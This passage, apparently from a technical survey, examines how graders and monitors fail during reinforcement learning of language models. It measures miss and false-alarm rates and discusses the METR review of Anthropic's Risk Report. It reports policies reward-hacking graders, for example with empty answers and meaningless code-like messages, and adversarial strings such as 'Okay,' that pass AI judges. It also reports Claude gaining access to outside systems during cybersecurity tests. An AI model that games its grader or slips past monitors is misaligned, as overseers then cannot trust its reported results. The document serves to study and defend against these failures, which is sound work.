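Gupta and Joshi list as unresolved whether developers should maximise J or prioritise precision, the share of passed outputs that are sound. They attribute the advice to prioritise precision to Plesner and colleagues, whose current paper no longer supports it, and the advice to maximise J to Rad and colleagues, who also call missed flaws "especially dangerous".

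Part of the disagreement disappears once the use of the grader is clear. For a given task, precision depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, (1 − f)/m, while J is their difference. Consider a strict grader that misses 1% of flaws and rejects 60% of sound answers, and a balanced one that misses 20% and rejects 5%:

| | Strict grader | Balanced grader |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Passed answers that are sound, if 2% of all answers are | 45% | 9% |
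| Passed answers that are sound, if 50% of all answers are | 98% | 83% |
| Speed of learning at 2% sound, relative to an error-free grader | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Speed of learning at 50% sound, relative to an error-free grader | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The speeds apply when errors are random and GRPO uses groups of 16. The strict grader is much better for choosing an answer to submit, but the balanced one is better for training.

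The case for prioritizing misses over false alarms is strongest when the policy can learn to trigger misses, because J and precision measured before training then don't predict what the grader will pass later. Making the grader stricter is worthwhile if it closes that loophole and the grader still accepts some correct answer to each problem. Catching other flaws would lower the average miss rate, but it would leave the loophole open and add false alarms.

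A grader that scores better on both criteria can still be worse to train against. El Mansouri and colleagues found that AceMath-7B-RM had a lower miss rate, higher precision and a higher J (0.59 against 0.46) than Llama3.1-8B-ORM. Without correction, training against AceMath-7B-RM still gave lower accuracy in all three comparisons, by 1.7, 4.1 and 11.5 points. The two smaller gaps could be chance, but the largest is less likely to be. One likely reason for it is that both graders' error rates were measured using correct answers with altered numbers, while in training they had to grade the policies' own mistakes.

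## Checking and repairing a grader while the model trains

Error rates measured before training show how a grader handles the outputs the model produces at that point. Training changes those outputs, so the rates can go out of date, along with any threshold, penalty or correction based on them. The developer has to keep measuring during the run and repair the grader when it gets worse.

### Why measured error rates go out of date

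A grader's miss rate can rise because the policy learns a loophole, as it did with the planted keywords, but it may also rise just because the policy gets better at the task. The sharp fall in one judge's flaw recall, mentioned earlier, comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once.

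Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other errors that were easy to see. Strong models were more likely to overlook something early, such as one of the possible cases, and then reason consistently from the mistake. Using GPT-4o as the judge instead of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not help much. With either judge, filtering a strong model's maths solutions raised the share of correct ones by about 10 percentage points at most.

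False alarms depended more on how hard the problem was. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the false-alarm rate in this study was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Both error rates may therefore rise when a developer gives an improving policy harder problems.

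If the judge keeps rejecting 5% of sound answers while its flaw recall drops, J falls from 0.63 to 0.12, and the break-even penalty rises from 1.6 to 8.3 times the gain from cheating.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi treat this kind of drift as a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer. There is direct evidence of it in one weaker kind of grader, which rewards a policy for agreeing with its own most common answer. In one such run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

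### Grading a sample of current outputs

The first check is to have a stronger grader score a sample of the policy's latest outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the grader's rates of missed flaws and false alarms on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A developer needs to measure these rates more often, because some policies in the survey had settled on an exploit within about 170 steps.

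The sample should include both passed and rejected outputs. Suppose the grader passes 700 of 1,000 recent outputs. The stronger grader rechecks 100 of the passes and finds 6 flawed, then rechecks 100 of the rejections and finds 10 sound. Scaled up to all 1,000 outputs, that gives:

| | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (700) | 658 | 42 |
| Rejected (300) | 30 | 270 |

The miss rate is 42/312, or 13%, and the false-alarm rate is 30/688, or 4%. A developer who rechecked only the passes would find that 6% of them were flawed but could not work out either rate.

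These estimates are rough, because finding 6 flaws in 100 passes is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 13%, and so with a miss rate of about 5% to 25%. The stronger grader also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 3% of sound outputs, it would add about 20 false cases to the 42 real missed flaws, so people need to inspect a sample of the disagreements. Inspection also guards against a policy that has learned to mislead both graders, as one did with GPT-OSS-120B.

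### How many flawed outputs to label

Suppose a miss rate of 5% is acceptable and 10% is not. With 200 randomly chosen flawed outputs, a developer should expect about 10 misses at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. Chance moves these counts by three or four in a typical sample, so a reasonable rule is to raise a warning at 16. The table shows how such rules perform when each warning level keeps unnecessary warnings to 5% or less:

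| Flawed outputs labelled | Misses that trigger a warning | Chance of a warning if m = 5% | Chance of a warning if m = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% |
| 400 | 28 | 5% | 98% |

About 200 flawed outputs are enough for a fairly reliable check. If 8% of outputs are flawed, finding 200 requires labelling about 2,500. Comparing the rates measured at two steps, such as 100 and 300, with the same reliability requires about 400 flawed outputs from each step.

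Reading the missed flaws can reveal an exploit sooner than counting them. If 1% of flawed outputs use a new loophole, the miss rate barely changes, but a random sample of 200 flawed outputs has an 87% chance of including at least one that uses it. A reader who sees an answer consisting of the word "Solution" can search for others like it.

### When training reward and true reward separate

The next check is to plot the training reward beside the true reward. With a pass-or-fail grader, and with a as the share of outputs that are sound, the difference between them is:

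training reward − true reward = (1 − a)m − af

If the error rates stay fixed, this gap narrows as the policy improves, because there are fewer flaws to miss and more sound outputs to reject. With m = 10% and f = 5%, it shrinks from 7 points when 20% of outputs are sound to 2.5 points when half are. So if the gap widens while the true reward is rising or flat, the grader is missing a larger share of flaws or rejecting a smaller share of sound outputs.

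A grader can be inaccurate even when the gap is zero. If half the outputs are sound and both error rates are 20%, the two kinds of error cancel exactly. This is another reason to estimate m and f separately.

Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the grader was an ordinary program that checked whether a model's logical rule gave the right labels. The policy learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. The grader's reward and the true reward began to separate at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a scale of 10. A developer who can measure the true reward only occasionally could use a signal that is easier to obtain between measurements, such as the policy's log-probabilities in the rubric experiments.

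The survey's reporting protocol asks researchers to publish the true reward beside the training reward, and results for both the final checkpoint and the best one. It also asks for:

- the grader's version and settings, and the identity of any separate grader used for evaluation
- results from several random seeds and more than one model family
- a comparison run with random rewards
- results for individual problems or categories as well as averages.

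A model can lose abilities without its average accuracy falling. In one study, models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Probing the grader with flawed outputs

A developer can also look for misses that the policy has not yet found by giving the grader outputs known to be flawed. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* for a Meta benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Their grader compares an agent's actions with a reference sequence, requiring exact matches for details such as an email's ID and using an AI judge for free text. The team altered the reference actions, some in ways that should change the verdict and others in ways that should not, then checked the grader's response.

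They note that such tests catch only behaviour that the designers anticipated, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The grader matched the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an AI judge given all the actions and criteria at once. Judging by the published precision and recall, the AI judge passed about a third of the failed runs, while the grader passed less than 1%. The runs came from agents built on various models, so these rates may not hold for a policy trained against the grader.

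Automated search can find flaws that designers would not think of. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used each judge's own predictions to generate short strings that might appear where an answer should be, and kept those that changed the judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string passed on more than 90% of the problems tested when submitted as the entire answer. Qwen3-30B, used as a judge, accepted "Okay," as the answer to 85% of MATH problems.

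A policy is more likely to write a full solution than a single word. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of wrong solutions, the miss rate was 58.1% for the specialised grader Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

A grader can do well on such a probe and still be unsafe to train against. Another specialised grader, general-verifier, accepted these strings less than 4% of the time on every dataset. When the researchers used it as the reward, all five training runs collapsed. The policy wrote unfinished solutions with no answer, and the grader generated an answer itself and approved it.

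### Retraining a judge on its failures

If a probe finds a weakness, the simplest repair is to filter out the strings that exploit it. Removing strings that contained special formatting markers or words such as "answer" cut Omni-Judge's miss rate on unfamiliar strings from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered Qwen3-30B's miss rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also caused misses.

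Li and colleagues therefore retrained the judges, fine-tuning each on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats. The other half included the strings on their own, the strings placed inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. To test the repair, they trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten runs with each version of the judge, and each run produced 8,000 outputs.

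| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flaws per run, mean | 655 | 42 |
| Missed flaws per run, median | 168 | 40 |
| Runs that collapsed (200 or more missed flaws) | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rewarded outputs that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |

A few very bad runs account for much of the original judge's mean, so the medians better describe a typical run. On GSM8K, retraining reduced collapsed runs from three in ten to none. Across both datasets, 88% of the original judge's misses were empty outputs, and retraining nearly eliminated these.

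The retrained judge may have rejected many correct answers. If it missed 42 flaws and 87.9% of the outputs it rewarded were correct, it rewarded roughly 350 of 8,000 outputs, or 4%. By the researchers' rough measure of accuracy, 19% of the outputs were correct. That figure is probably too high, because any output containing the right answer counts as correct, but a high false-alarm rate could explain part of the difference.

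A second search, using two other models, produced 3,954 more strings, and some still misled the retrained Omni-Judge. Its miss rate on them was 12% after the best version of retraining and 31% after a simpler one. These failures do not apply directly to the judge in the training runs. When the researchers repeated the search on the retrained Qwen3-30B, none of 807 candidate strings misled it.

Whether retraining helps can depend on the choice of training examples. Ten strings chosen to cover nine types of weakness cut Omni-Judge's miss rate on unfamiliar strings from 30% to 4%. Fifty strings, most of them from two types, raised the rate to 99.9%. Each result comes from one fine-tuning run, but the second is a reason to test a retrained judge on failures left out of its training data.

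Repairing a grader partway through a run does not undo what the policy has learned. Suppose 99% of a policy's answers are now empty, and a fifth of the rest are correct. With a repaired, error-free grader and groups of 16, only about 3% of groups would contain an answer that passes, and the policy would learn nothing from the others. Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread would usually be faster. In the planted-error experiments, the rewarded keywords persisted even when training occasionally used a perfect grader.

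### Repairing tests and adding a check

Code tests need a different kind of repair. Rajan built an automated loop for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had scored poorly in the audit. A language model wrote new tests to reject the known wrong patches. The loop ran each new test on the reference solution and discarded the test if that solution failed. An AI judge then decided whether the remaining tests would catch the wrong patches. If not, the loop repeated.

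| Version of the loop | Tasks counted as repaired, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| AI judge only | 10 |
| Judge and reference check, no second attempts | 3 |
| Judge, reference check and second attempts | 9 |

The first result is misleading because most of the new tests rejected the reference solution, and the AI judge missed flaws of this kind. The reference check removed seven tasks, and second attempts recovered six of them. The full loop cost $3.60 in model usage. Simply asking for more tests worked as well as asking for different kinds of tests.

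The nine repairs still depend on the AI judge's opinion, because the loop never ran the new tests on the wrong patches, which would be an easy way to confirm that the tests work. A test can also reject correct solutions even if the reference solution passes it. At least two of the 14 tasks with known gaps scored well enough overall to stay out of the loop. Rajan did not test whether the repairs improve training.

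When Froger and colleagues used the Gaia2 grader as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the agent's only graded action is its final message to the user. The policy filled the message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. These messages contained no useful information, but the AI judge passed them. The team then added a check of the message's style that did not depend on the task, and they report that this prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. They give no figures for those experiments and do not say how many good messages the style check rejects.

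There is still little evidence that repairing a grader during training works. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against missed flaws that a model could exploit during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Developers can sometimes avoid repairs by auditing the tests before training, as Zhang did.

### What a quiet monitor proves

Monitors that watch AI systems in use raise the same problem, and nobody knows how much misconduct there is to find. If k incidents occur and a monitor misses each one independently with probability m, the chance that it reports nothing is m^k. At a 5% miss rate, a single incident has a 5% chance of going unreported. At 50%, it takes five incidents for the chance of no reports to fall below 5%, and at 90% it takes 29. If the miss rate is unknown, a lack of reports puts no upper limit on the number of incidents.

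Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The report covers the company's monitoring of internal use and tests of that monitoring. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

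The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed set while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in that set.

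The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This process found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Four incidents are a small test, though, because a process that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence of how well the process would catch other kinds of incidents.
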